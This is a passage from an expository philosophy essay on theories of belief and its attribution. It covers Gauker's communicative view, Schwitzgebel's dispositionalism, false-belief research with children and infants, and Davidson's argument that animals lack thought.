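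Fodor answers that foxes cause the symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs would go on causing it even if foxes no longer did. The symbol therefore means "dog". Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, explain the meaning of such states by their evolutionary or developmental history. Numbers are difficult for any causal theory, because the number seven doesn't seem to cause anything.

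### Gauker's case against mental content

In the second chapter of *Words Without Meaning*, Gauker attacks the idea that beliefs have propositions as their contents. Weatherson reports that Gauker first argues that theories which give each symbol its content separately face counterexamples. His main target is Fodor's theory. To illustrate, suppose someone learned about badgers from a picture book. Badgers now cause her badger symbol only because they look like the pictures, so by Fodor's test the symbol seems to mean "picture of a badger".

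Gauker finds theories that fix the contents of many symbols together more promising, but he thinks a version of an argument by Hilary Putnam refutes them all. To see the basic idea, suppose Vera's inner language has only two names, M and V, and one predicate, T. She knows two people: Milo, who is tall, and herself, who is not.

| | Natural reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| M stands for | Milo | Vera |
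| V stands for | Vera | Milo |
| T applies to a person if | that person is tall | the other person is tall |
| "M is T" | True | True |
| "V is T" | False | False |

The swap changes what every symbol is about, but it doesn't change which sentences are true or which follow from others. Such swaps are also possible in much larger languages. If truth and logical relations alone determined content, nothing would make Vera's thought "M is T" about Milo.

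The obvious reply is that Milo causes M when he walks into the room. Putnam answered that such replies only add more sentences, whose words one can reinterpret in the same way. A representationalist can respond that the causes themselves fix what M stands for, however anyone describes them. This seems right, but it takes her back to causal theories and their counterexamples. She might handle the badger case by combining the two approaches, since someone who thinks that badgers dig holes is presumably not thinking of pictures.

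Weatherson thinks Gauker goes through the replies to Putnam too quickly to convince anyone who already accepts one of them. He also warns that some of the problems Gauker raises for theories of meaning may arise for Gauker's own notion of an action according with a sentence. If inner symbols have no definite content because we can reinterpret them, Gauker must explain why leaving at half past four accords with "The party starts at five" on its ordinary reading and not on a reinterpreted one.

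Beliefs may have content even though no one has a finished theory of how they get it. People knew that children inherit features from their parents long before anyone understood how. But a representationalist who can't yet explain why Nora's token is about four o'clock can hardly object that Gauker has no complete rule for when one person may speak for another.

### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

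Dispositionalists think we can say what belief is without knowing what is in the head. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) compares believing something to being hot-tempered. People associate a cluster of tendencies with a hot temper, and a person who has enough of them is hot-tempered. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a dispositional stereotype. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he allows that scientists might construct the stereotypes instead of taking them from common sense.

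Someone who believes that there is beer in her fridge tends to look there when she wants a beer, feel surprised if there is none, and conclude that the fridge isn't empty. These tendencies concern her behaviour, conscious experience and thinking. Schwitzgebel holds that no single tendency is necessary or sufficient for the belief, and that whether she has it depends on how well she fits the overall stereotype of someone with that belief.

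A person may also have an excuse for not showing one of these tendencies. Joe, who is stingy, doesn't offer his guests a beer or even admit that he has any, but he still believes there is beer in his fridge. Harry's silence about tech stocks doesn't count against Schwitzgebel's account either, because asserting is only one tendency among many. Schwitzgebel has no exact rule for telling excused departures from real ones, but roughly, the rest of the pattern remains when a departure is excused. Joe may still think happily about his beer once his guests have gone.

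Sometimes a large part of the pattern is missing and there is no excuse. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet when she faces a new class, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when they make a good comment, and her bias affects her grading. Kaipeng sincerely judges that death isn't bad, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next morning and again the day after.

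Philosophers have proposed several verdicts on cases like these:

- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes what she professes. Gendler attributes reactions like hers to "alief", her word for automatic and habitual responses.
- On David Hunter's view, she believes the opposite of what she professes.
- On Darrell Rowbottom's view, her belief changes from one situation to another.
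- On Brie Gertler's view, she has both beliefs at once.

Schwitzgebel notes that these philosophers were not writing about his exact examples. He thinks Juliet is somewhere between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent. Zimmerman argues that it would be out of place to call someone like Ben ignorant or try to persuade him with arguments. Schwitzgebel agrees, but points out that Ben might well criticise himself for stupidly thinking the bridge was open. Similarly, we can praise Juliet for assessing the evidence well, but not for deep egalitarian convictions.

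His verdict is convincing for Juliet, whose reactions conflict with her judgement in many situations. It is less convincing for Ben, who may have believed all along that the bridge was closed and failed to remember it at the right moment, as people sometimes fail to remember a friend's name. The view also helps the colleagues of the manager who professes equality but rejects good applicants who aren't white. Once they know how she judges, feels and acts, they can decide whether she should keep reading applications without discovering what she believes "underneath".

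Schwitzgebel gives the attributor some freedom in how to describe such people. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. If a black student asks whether to take her class, we can fairly say that she doesn't think black people are as smart as white people. This concedes only a little to the idea that attributions are true relative to a stance, because Juliet's dispositions are the same whichever description we choose. In the same way, the reason someone is asking can affect whether it is right to call a man of five foot eleven tall without affecting his height.

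Schwitzgebel goes further and concedes that insisting one theory of belief is the real truth makes no more sense than insisting an ace is the highest card in every game. Juliet's tendencies are still facts about her, but on this view our purposes help determine which collections of tendencies we should count as beliefs.

The main objection to dispositionalism is that beliefs seem to cause what people do. As Moore (2023) describes in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Schwitzgebel contrasts his own "superficial" account, on which belief is a pattern, with "deep" accounts, on which it is whatever causes the pattern. If belief is only a pattern, "Sydney went to the fridge because she thought there was beer in it" may seem to mean only that she went because she tends to. A dispositionalist can reply that we still learn from the remark what else to expect of her, just as "He shouted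 because he is hot-tempered" leads us to expect more shouting. But we don't learn what made her get up, which we might have wanted to know.

Schwitzgebel thinks it is too early to say that belief attributions report inner sentences. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism if scientists could point to the structure a person has when she believes, for example, that her daughter is at school. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, he accuses representationalists of "reifying a cartoon sketch of the mind" and asks which representations cause a particular action. When Sydney acts, for example, the cause might be a representation that means "There is beer in the fridge", "There is a lager on the top shelf" or "There is something cold to drink in the kitchen". A representationalist can say that several of them contributed, but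 must then explain how to find out which ones.

Cases like Juliet's don't settle this dispute. In 2002, Schwitzgebel argued that such cases are a problem for representationalists because a representation seems to be either present or absent. He later granted that this impression comes mainly from the metaphor of a belief box, since a representation could play the role of belief only in part.

### If nothing fits the description

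Eliminativists can agree with functionalists about what attributions of belief report, but they think all such reports are false. On Lewis's account, if no states came close to having the roles that common sense describes, "belief", "desire" and the rest would name nothing.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued in 1990 that certain "connectionist" models of the brain threaten belief in this way. In these models, a network of simple units can store everything it has learned in the same set of connections, so there may be no separate state for each belief. If Nora's brain works like this, perhaps no state in it is the belief that caused her to leave at half past three. But Papineau (1996) points out in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that whether it would follow that there are no beliefs depends on whether having such an internal causal structure is part of the definition of "belief". It probably isn't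 part of the ordinary meaning, since few people would stop saying that Nora thinks the party starts at four because of a discovery about how her brain stores information. Such a discovery threatens dispositionalism even less, because dispositionalists make no claims about how the brain stores anything.

### When two people behave alike but differ inside

Lewis can be both a functionalist and an interpretivist because many of his principles for interpreting Karl are also platitudes about what beliefs and desires do. A functionalist also requires something in the person to occupy the role the platitudes describe, but this requirement may be weak. In the small theory of drinking, we specified *x* and *y* entirely by what happens to a person and what she then does.

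Suppose Ruth and Iris would say and do the same things in every possible circumstance. When Ruth sees a glass of water, a single state forms in her brain and contributes to everything she does about it, such as drinking it, offering it to a friend or moving a book out of its way. In Iris, seeing the glass sets up a separate mechanism for each of these actions. A functionalist who counts all of Iris's mechanisms as one state will say she believes that there is water. But then almost anything that produced the right behaviour would count as a belief, and the functionalist may have to agree with Dennett even about Block's machine with its stored conversations. A functionalist who requires a single state that combines with other states will say Iris lacks the belief, although nobody could discover this from her behaviour.

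For Fodor, whether Iris has the belief would depend on whether she has an inner sentence about the water in the right role. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would also consider how she acquires, stores and changes such representations. Schwitzgebel would consider how she feels and thinks. On his view, she has the belief if finding the glass empty would surprise her and she draws the usual conclusions from seeing it full. If she would only act surprised, she fits the stereotype for that belief less well.

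In practice, people who differed this much inside would almost certainly behave differently at some point. If Ruth learned that the glass contained vodka, a change in one state could correct everything she was about to do. Iris would have to change each mechanism separately, and if she missed one, she might still offer the glass to a child. So even someone who thinks that belief consists entirely in behaviour has a reason to examine a person's inner workings, because they may show what the person would do in situations that haven't yet arisen.

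Ruth and Iris would always behave alike, so the question is whether their inner organisation helps make it true that they believe something or is only evidence of how they would behave. If Iris's friends of forty years learned about her separate mechanisms, they would probably go on saying what she thinks and wants. They would be much less willing to do so if they found that a stranger had been choosing her every word through a radio receiver. Ordinary attributions may therefore require that a person's behaviour come from her own perception and reasoning, while leaving open how her brain carries them out.

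## Whether attributions serve to predict behaviour or to carry on conversation

Functionalists, and interpretivists such as Dennett, mostly assume that people attribute beliefs and desires to explain and predict behaviour. On this view, when Nora's brother says, "She thinks it starts at four," the main use of his remark is to let his friends work out when she will arrive. Gauker thinks that people use such remarks mainly to bring others into a conversation, and that explaining behaviour with them derives from this use. If he is wrong, he loses his reason for holding that a theory of attribution is already a theory of belief.

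### Whether predictions need beliefs

In *Words Without Meaning*, Gauker argues that people overrate how well they can explain one another by citing beliefs and desires, and overrate their predictions even more. He also argues that wherever such an explanation seems to work, another that mentions neither beliefs nor desires works equally well. According to Weatherson, Gauker supports this by examining several cases that his opponents would count as paradigms of success.

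Gauker returns to the subject with Matthew Van Cleave in *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*. Suppose someone says of a boy, "He always wants to eat the french fries first," and predicts that he will start with them tonight. Van Cleave and Gauker say that the prediction rests on how the boy usually behaves, and that "wants" only describes the habit.

In the Sally-Anne experiment, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. On one interpretation, a child who predicts that Sally will look in the basket may only have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. If the child adds that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, the child may be inferring the thought from the prediction rather than the other way round.

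But a rule like this covers only one kind of case. Suppose a friend tells Sally on her way back that Anne has moved the marble to the box. Sally will now look there, although she last saw the marble in the basket. We could add a rule that people look where others tell them to, but it fails if Sally knows that her friend is a liar. A rule may work as well in any particular case, but someone who asks what Sally thinks doesn't need a new rule each time, because what Sally saw, what she heard and whom she trusts all affect where she thinks the marble is.

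Gauker could accept this and say that people rarely make such predictions. Much everyday prediction does rest on habit and custom, and in 2010 Van Cleave and Gauker knew of no study showing that people need attributions of desire to predict behaviour reliably. But his opponents need only show that people sometimes succeed in predicting an action from a belief when no simpler rule would have worked, because even occasional success is evidence about what beliefs do.

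Gauker must also say what people are doing when they explain an action by a belief and a desire. According to Tooming, Gauker's answer in *Thinking Out Loud* is that they attribute a kind of inner conversation. On this account, someone who explains why Sydney walked to the fridge requests on her behalf that she get a beer, and asserts on her behalf that there is beer in the fridge. It is hard to see how this would explain her walk. If something like this conversation really went on in Sydney, it looks like an inner cause, and otherwise the explanation shows that walking to the fridge was sensible but not why she did it.

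### From passing on orders to explaining mistakes

Van Cleave and Gauker describe two scenes in which children attribute attitudes without explaining or predicting anything. In one, a mother tells her daughter Sally that she and Billy should pick up their toys. Sally tells Billy, "Mom wants us to put away the toys." In the other, the children don't know when a birthday party starts. Sally asks their friend Markie and reports, "Markie thinks the party starts at four o'clock." She could have said that it starts at four, but if Markie isn't very reliable, she may not want to take responsibility for his answer.

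They place these remarks at the third of six levels, both for desire and for belief:

| Level | Attributing desires | Attributing beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expressing | "I want to get up there," as a way of asking for a lift | "I think it's raining," as a hedge |
| 2. Repeating | "She wants to get up there," from an older child who heard her say so | "He thinks the candy is in the box," after he said, "I think the candy is in the box" |
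| 3. Conveying | "Mom wants us to put away the toys," passing on an order | "Markie thinks the party starts at four o'clock," passing on an answer |
| 4. Working out | "She wants to find the glue-stick," to get help for a girl searching a drawer | "He thinks the seventh book is better than the sixth," after he praised one and criticised the other |
| 5. Explaining | The remark about the glue-stick, as an answer to "Why is she searching the drawer?" | "They thought the party started at three," about children who came an hour early |
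| 6. Predicting | "She wants the glue-stick, so she'll try the drawer" | "She thinks the marble is in the basket, so she'll look there" |

Van Cleave and Gauker doubt that anyone reaches the sixth level. They regard the third as primary, though not the earliest. A child may collect baseball cards before she sees a game, but nobody would collect them if there were no baseball. Similarly, a toddler can use "I want" to ask to be lifted before she can attribute a desire to anyone, but on their view the phrase may have this use only because other people use "want" to pass on commands.

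At the fourth level, we attribute a belief to someone because we can infer that he would agree with a claim if we asked him and he were free to speak candidly. This is close to the rule Gauker rejected in Harry's case. Van Cleave and Gauker can reply that they are describing how people work out what to say on someone's behalf, not what makes it correct, but then the hierarchy doesn't supply the missing rule either.

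They use it to explain why children talk about wanting before they talk about thinking. To pass on her mother's order, Sally has to understand who gave it, whether that person has authority, and whether the order still stands. To pass on Markie's answer, she has to see that the starting time matters to their plans and that Markie may be able to supply it. She also has to see that Billy might trust him even if she doesn't. Van Cleave and Gauker take for granted that this is harder. They also make some predictions:

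- Children should learn to judge how reliable speakers are shortly before they learn to attribute false beliefs.
- Practice with "say" and "tell" should help with false beliefs more than practice with "know" and "forget", because people can say false things but can't know them.
- Solving problems in a group should help too, if someone's mistaken claim sometimes spoils the result.
- Practice with conflicting orders should make it easier to attribute conflicting desires.

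They find some support for the first prediction in a 2004 study by Clément, Koenig and Harris, in which four- and five-year-olds judged speakers by whether they gave correct answers but three-year-olds did not.

### What changes at about four

In a standard false-belief task, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. In another, a child sees a box of Smarties, says it contains Smarties, and then finds pencils inside. The experimenter asks what a friend waiting in another room will think is in the box, and young children answer "pencils".

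A 2001 meta-analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson pooled many such studies, covering several languages and cultures. As Van Cleave and Gauker report it, children go from failing reliably to passing between 40 and 55 months of age, with most studies nearer the lower figure. The younger children consistently give the wrong answer rather than guessing, as if everyone knew what they know, and they do no better when asked what they themselves thought a moment ago.

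On the communicative conception, the experimenter is asking the child for the absent friend's contribution to a conversation about the box. The conversation is strange because the child and the experimenter both know what is in the box. Van Cleave and Gauker suggest that this partly explains why the task is hard, and why children do better when they are trying to trick someone, since they then have a use for the wrong answer.

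In a 1999 study that followed children over time, Astington and Jenkins found that language scores predicted later scores on false-belief tests, but not the reverse. The psychologist Jill de Villiers traces this to one piece of grammar, the "that"-clause with a tensed verb, which can be false inside a true sentence. In one of her tests, children hear that a mother said she bought apples when she bought oranges, and are then asked what she said. Three-year-olds typically answer "oranges". De Villiers and Pyers found in 2002 that children's ability to remember false reports of this kind predicted their later success on false-belief tests better than their general language did.

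Training studies are better evidence about causes. Lohmann and Tomasello (2003) showed children sixteen objects, twelve of them deceptive, such as a sponge that looked like a stone. One group practised "that"-clauses without emphasising the deception. Another group talked about the deceptive appearances without using "that"-clauses. Both groups improved about equally on false-belief tasks, and more than children who saw the objects with little comment. Children who received both kinds of training improved most. Practice with the grammar therefore helps, but children can also improve without it.

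In a study by Hale and Tager-Flusberg (2003), some children practised "that"-clauses only with verbs of communication, such as "say". They later did as well on false-belief tasks as children who had trained on those tasks, and better than children who had practised relative clauses. Similarly, Schick and colleagues (2007) found that deaf children whose language was delayed were also late to pass false-belief tasks, even in caring and stimulating homes. The best of several predictors of their performance was whether they understood false clauses after verbs such as "tell".

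Other studies found no special role for grammar. Ruffman and colleagues reported in 2003 that grammar predicted success no better than children's grasp of word meanings, though they didn't test "that"-clauses separately. Cheung (2006) found that among Cantonese-speaking children, general language ability predicted success as well as a grasp of "that"-clauses did.

Hale and Tager-Flusberg's result is the best evidence for the communicative conception, because it connects understanding what people think with understanding what they say. But Sellars would have expected it too. In his story, Jones models thoughts on utterances, so a child who has learned that people can say false things should find it easier to learn that they can think them. Deaf children who miss much of the talk around them would also miss much of the evidence they need to build a theory of inner states.

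### Wanting comes before thinking

German poses a problem for de Villiers. English-speaking children can say "Mommy wants Andy to go to bed" without a tensed clause, but German speakers have to use one, saying literally "The mother wants that Andreas in the bed goes." If this grammar were what made thinking hard for children to understand, those learning German should find questions about wanting just as hard as questions about thinking. Perner and colleagues tested this in 2003 with children aged two years five months to three years seven months. The children did very well on questions about what a mother wanted Andy to do, but very poorly on questions about what she thought he was doing.

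Van Cleave and Gauker can explain this because they think children need both the grammar and some practice in weighing what people tell them. Josef Perner's explanation is that children have to understand that people have different perspectives on the world. He expects young children to have similar trouble with desires when two people can't both get what they want.

In a study by Moore and colleagues (1995), children played a card game against a character called Fat Cat. At one point they needed a red card while he needed a blue one, and three- and four-year-olds couldn't say which colour he wanted. Van Cleave and Gauker explain this by how children understand orders. At first, a child treats one of two conflicting orders as cancelling the other. Later she sees that both are in force because different people gave them, and that she has to choose whom to obey. On this account, a child at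 the earlier stage who wants the next card to be red treats Fat Cat's order for a blue one as cancelled, so she has no order from him to report.

But the finding that conflict makes desires harder to report is in doubt. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) told children about Susi, who says the boat should go to the tree, and Tom, who says it should go to the house. When the two shared a boat, only one could get what they wanted, but when they had separate boats, both could. Children reported the desires equally well in both cases, and did better than on a false-belief task. Van Cleave and Gauker object that a child could succeed by repeating what Susi said. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't show that conflict has this effect, and that claim still depends heavily on the card game.

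*Core Intuitions of Psychological Non-Contradiction* (2026) suggests that even infants may connect conflicting goals with different people. In its first study, infants saw an outcome with either one person or two. The difference in looking time between the two outcomes depended on whether the scene involved contrary goals (*p* = .044). If the result holds up, children have some sense that conflicts are between people long before they can follow an argument over whose orders to obey. The result is marginal, though, and looking times are hard to interpret.

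### Infants and the problem of replication

Researchers have used looking times to argue that infants attribute false beliefs well before they can converse. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds a person who had not seen an object move. The infants looked longer when she reached where the object really was than when she reached where she had last seen it, as though they expected her to act on her false belief. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) call the early evidence "a scientific sensation". Later studies used other methods, and Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, still counts such results as successes by toddlers. Woo also notes that much older children struggle to judge someone whose false belief led her to do something she didn't intend, because they focus on the outcome.

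If infants do attribute beliefs, this ability can't begin with reporting what others say. Van Cleave and Gauker set the infant studies aside and try to explain only the traditional tasks. They are entitled to limit their explanation, but the infant studies would still undermine their larger claim that people begin to attribute beliefs by extending the practice of assertion.

The looking times have simpler explanations. Tooming favours Cecilia Heyes's suggestion that the infants respond to new arrangements of colours, shapes and movements. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* lists others. Infants may follow a rule such as "people go to where they last saw something", or they may "register" a belief without connecting it to the person's other mental states. As *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* points out, a longer look might mean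 surprise, interest, confusion or preference.

Several of the original results have also been hard to reproduce. In a 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, two-year-olds looked towards the place where a mistaken person would search before the person searched there. Hernik, Kampis and colleagues, including two of the original authors, repeated the study with the original stimuli and 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021), they conclude that the method doesn't reliably prompt children to predict actions, so it can't measure whether children understand false beliefs.

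In *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, Powell and colleagues confirmed that two-year-olds are sensitive to whether another person is ignorant of something. But when they measured 18-month-olds' looking times, the infants seemed to have no clear expectation about what a mistaken person would do.

The largest recent test comes from the ManyBabies project, in which many laboratories run the same experiment. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), including Baillargeon, began with a simpler distinction than the one between true and false belief. They asked whether people look in different places depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not do so as predicted. Toddlers in pilot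 studies had, however, anticipated an agent's action from her goal. Schuwerk and colleagues leave open whether toddlers lack the ability or the task failed to bring it out, and they did not test false beliefs.

Studies still report positive results, but some are puzzling. In *Evidence of spontaneous mentalizing in children*, a 2025 study, 34 neurotypical children looked towards the correct place more often than chance when an agent had a false belief (*p* = .024), but not when she had a true one (*p* = .141). A child who tracks the agent's beliefs should do so in both cases. The researchers used only the false-belief trials in their later analyses, so the result is weak evidence that these children were tracking her beliefs.

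Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) concluded that it was very much an open question whether infants have a rich understanding of minds, and newer results haven't settled it. Gauker's opponents can no longer rely on infant studies as confidently as they could around 2010. But failed replications don't show that infants can't attribute beliefs, and even if infants can't, Gauker would still have to show that children learn to attribute them through conversation.

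### Adults who have lost their grammar

Some adults with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, pass false-belief tasks although their grammar is severely impaired. In 2006, Apperly and colleagues described a patient who could even work out what one person thinks about another person's thoughts. Such people evidently don't need to say "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" to themselves in order to know what Sally will do.

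Van Cleave and Gauker reply that these patients had normal language until well into adulthood, and may keep a kind of language-based thought that they can no longer put into sentences. Tooming calls this ad hoc. The reply is reasonable if the claim is only that people need language to *learn* to attribute beliefs, since they might keep the ability after losing language, as someone who goes deaf can still remember tunes. But Van Cleave and Gauker also claim that attributing beliefs requires a linguistic medium. If a patient can still do the reasoning but can neither produce nor understand the sentences, Van Cleave and Gauker need independent evidence that his reasoning is linguistic.

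The distinction between learning an ability and exercising it also limits what the evidence from children can show. Many children learn number words by reciting them while touching one object after another, but the meaning of "seven" has nothing to do with touching. Similarly, "thinks" could name an inner state even if every child first learned the word by passing on what people said. Van Cleave and Gauker accept something like this when they say that a toddler's "I want to get up there" may literally state that she has a desire, and be true or false accordingly, even if she uses it only as a request. Their comparison with baseball cards is about which use depends on the other, and the ages at which children learn each use can't settle that.

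### Pointing on another's behalf

Tooming takes the evidence from aphasia as a reason to change the communicative conception. People communicate by pointing as well as by speaking, and toddlers point before they can say much. He distinguishes pointing at something to get it from pointing to draw someone's attention to it. We can grant or refuse what someone requests by pointing. If a woman looking for her glasses points at a drawer, we can also agree or disagree that they are in it.

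Tooming proposes that attributing a belief can mean treating someone as if she had pointed something out, and attributing a desire can mean treating her as if she had pointed at something to get it. The attributor can imagine the gesture without making it. Camaioni and colleagues (2004) found that infants point to get things before they point to share attention. Similarly, children learn to talk about wanting before they learn to talk about thinking, though Tooming admits that the connection is speculative.

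He expects toddlers to attribute beliefs when they help someone, and cites a 2009 study in which Buttelmann and colleagues found that 18-month-olds took a person's false belief into account when helping that person. He still explains the looking-time results by novelty, because the infants in those experiments only watch. Some researchers have found little connection between how children do on looking tasks and on helping tasks, which fits his distinction between the two. But other kinds of non-verbal false-belief tests have also failed to replicate, so the helping results may need the same caution.

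His proposal applies most easily to beliefs about where things are. A toddler can point at a drawer, but no simple gesture would tell Billy that a party starts at four. Helping also seems to involve prediction. If a child points to the right drawer because she sees that the woman is about to open the wrong one, the child has anticipated what the woman will do. The evidence therefore doesn't show that toddlers need attributions only to communicate.

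### How often conversation calls for beliefs

Philosophers influenced by Paul Grice think that people in conversation constantly infer what the others have in mind. Their critics answer that this would be too slow, and cite evidence that people who do well on standard tests of attributing beliefs also tend to do well on tests of self-control and other demanding mental tasks. Westra and Nagel argue in *Mindreading in Conversation* that each side is right about a different kind of attribution, because keeping track of what others know is easy and goes on all the time, while attributing beliefs that may be false is harder and less common.

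When Sally asks Markie when the party starts, she treats him as knowing something that she doesn't. If he says that it starts at four and she trusts him, she adds this to her own beliefs. If he says that it starts at five in the morning, she will doubt him and have to keep what he thinks separate from what she accepts, which Westra and Nagel call "decoupling". They also cite records of ordinary speech in which "know" is more common than "think" or "believe". This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people often say "you know" or "I don't know" without considering anyone's state of mind.

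Westra and Nagel expect people to attribute beliefs mainly when repairing misunderstandings, arguing or deceiving. If correct, that would give some support to Gauker's view that attributing beliefs plays only a small part in most dealings between people. Bartsch and Wellman similarly observed in 1995 that many of young children's early uses of "think" and "want" in everyday speech came up in disputes and not in explanations of behaviour.

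Their account also raises a difficulty for him. If Sally has to regard Markie as knowing the answer before she asks, then conversation already depends on attributing a state of mind. Van Cleave and Gauker require only that she recognise she can get guidance by asking. That may be enough if asking Markie has worked before, but it is less plausible if she has never asked him anything and picks him because she saw him open an invitation.

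Deception is the hardest of these uses for Gauker to explain. Suppose Markie wants Billy to miss the cake and tells him that the party starts at six. Markie expects Billy to believe this and therefore come late. Gauker could say that Markie relies only on the fact that people usually act on what others tell them. But a careful liar also considers whether Billy has seen the invitation, whether he will ask someone else, and whether he still remembers the last trick, because each affects what Billy will think and so when he will leave home.

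## Whether a believer must be able to speak

In a story by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, a dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog doesn't see this, so it puts its paws on the trunk of the oak and barks up into the branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak tree," and would almost certainly be right.

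Davidson disagrees, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that a creature can't have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of others. This is a demanding form of claim (c), that the subject must be able to communicate. He doesn't mean that thinking is silent talking, or that every thought needs a sentence to express it. He also denies that we can fully explain either thought or language in terms of the other.

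His fullest argument is in "Rational Animals" (1982). Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011) sets out its three premises, which are roughly these:

1. A creature with any propositional attitude must have many beliefs.
2. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Couto (2022) argues in *Can There be Thought Without Words?* that Davidson meant only that we could never confirm that animals think. This reading is hard to reconcile with "Rational Animals", where Davidson says that being rational is just having propositional attitudes and ends by claiming that only communicators are rational.

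### One belief among many

If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, Davidson asks, does the dog think the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? He finds it hard to make sense of the question. Couto gives a similar example, in which a dog called Fido wags his tail because his owner, the President of the United States, is home. It seems odd to ask whether Fido believes that the President is home. Because attributions of belief are opaque, Davidson doubts that we are attributing a belief at all if we can't say which descriptions fit the dog's way of thinking.

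One could say only, on a *de re* reading, that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it. Davidson replies that the dog must still think of the tree in some way. To think of it as a tree, the dog needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn.

Davidson is right that a belief can't exist on its own. But a dog that chases cats has related expectations, for instance that cats run away and that they can climb where dogs can't follow. We can also investigate how the dog picks out the tree it thinks the cat climbed. If someone rubbed the cat's blanket on a beech and the dog ran to the beech, it would seem to be looking for the tree that smelled of cat. The dog doesn't know that trees need water, but neither do toddlers, and Davidson accepts that there is no fixed list of beliefs a creature must have. He concedes that the dependence of beliefs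 on other beliefs suggests only that there can't be much thought without language.

### Putting a dog's belief into human words

In *Animal Belief*, Fellows describes a dog that rushes up to a piece of bone-shaped plastic. Fellows grants that the best way to explain this may be to treat the dog as believing there was a bone on the lawn, but denies that the dog literally believed it.

Stephen Stich had raised a related problem in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). A dog seems to have states that work much as human beliefs do, but a dog that knows nothing about skeletons hardly shares our concept of a bone. The dog has beliefs if it only needs states that work like beliefs, but perhaps not if a belief must also have a content that we can state.

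The lack of exact words is mainly a problem for the person attributing the belief. Davidson allows that people can have thoughts for which there are no words, so he can't rule out a dog's belief just because no English sentence fits it. A listener can also learn a good deal from "Fido thinks there's a bone on the lawn", such as that Fido will run over, sniff and try to chew. The sentence would mislead only a listener who concluded that Fido expected to find part of a skeleton.

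Functionalists can accept such rough descriptions. They ask whether seeing the cat run towards the oak put Malcolm's dog into a state that, together with its desire to catch the cat, sent it to the oak. Dispositionalists would look at how much of the usual pattern of belief the dog shows. It runs to the oak, stares upwards and would probably be startled if the cat strolled out of the garage. Its silence is even easier to excuse than that of stingy Joe, who won't admit that he has beer. But the dog fails to draw many conclusions that a person would draw, so it may fit the pattern only in part.

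Interpretivists disagree about whether a believer must be able to speak. Dennett can say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. Davidson thinks that actions alone leave open too many explanations, and his interpreter narrows them down by learning which sentences a speaker accepts. Because a dog accepts no sentences, Davidson has a reason to expect more ties between interpretations of dogs than of people. But a tie over whether the dog thinks the cat is in "the oak" or "the tree that smells of cat" doesn't make it equally good to interpret the dog as thinking the cat is in the maple.

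### Surprise

Davidson uses surprise to defend the premise that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. Davidson thinks that to be surprised, the man must notice a contrast between what he believed and what he believes now, so he must have a belief about a belief. A loud noise, by contrast, could startle him even if he had no beliefs. Davidson adds that no creature could have the general stock of beliefs it needs to have any beliefs at all without being open to such surprises.

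But the man may be thinking only about the coin. He expects to find it, and when he doesn't, he starts looking on the floor. He can do all this without thinking that one of his beliefs was false.

Three-year-olds are a harder case for Davidson. After finding pencils in a Smarties box, a child that age will usually say that she thought there were pencils in it all along. She doesn't seem to notice the contrast between what she believed before and what she believes now, which Davidson's kind of surprise requires. If she never notices such contrasts, his argument implies that she has no beliefs, even though she can talk. He could reply that she has the concept of belief and the question confused her. That may be true, but then an animal's failure on a test for the concept is also weak evidence that the animal lacks it.

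### When the evidence turns out to be bad

Recent experiments have tested whether chimpanzees can assess their own evidence. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, report that chimpanzees changed their minds about where a reward was when the new evidence was stronger than the old, and kept to their first choice when the new evidence was weaker. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two such experiments with 15 chimpanzees. The experimenters hid food in one of two places, gave the chimpanzees evidence for one place and let them choose, then gave them evidence for the other and let them choose again. In both experiments, chimpanzees switched more often when weak evidence came first (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both *p* < .001).

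An animal could do this just by following the strongest clue, so the researchers also tried undermining the evidence without offering any for the alternative. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a cupboard that seems to contain apples. If you look again and see none, you have evidence that there are no apples. If you learn that someone put a hallucinogenic pill in your coffee, you have a reason to doubt that you saw apples, but no reason to think that the cupboard is empty.

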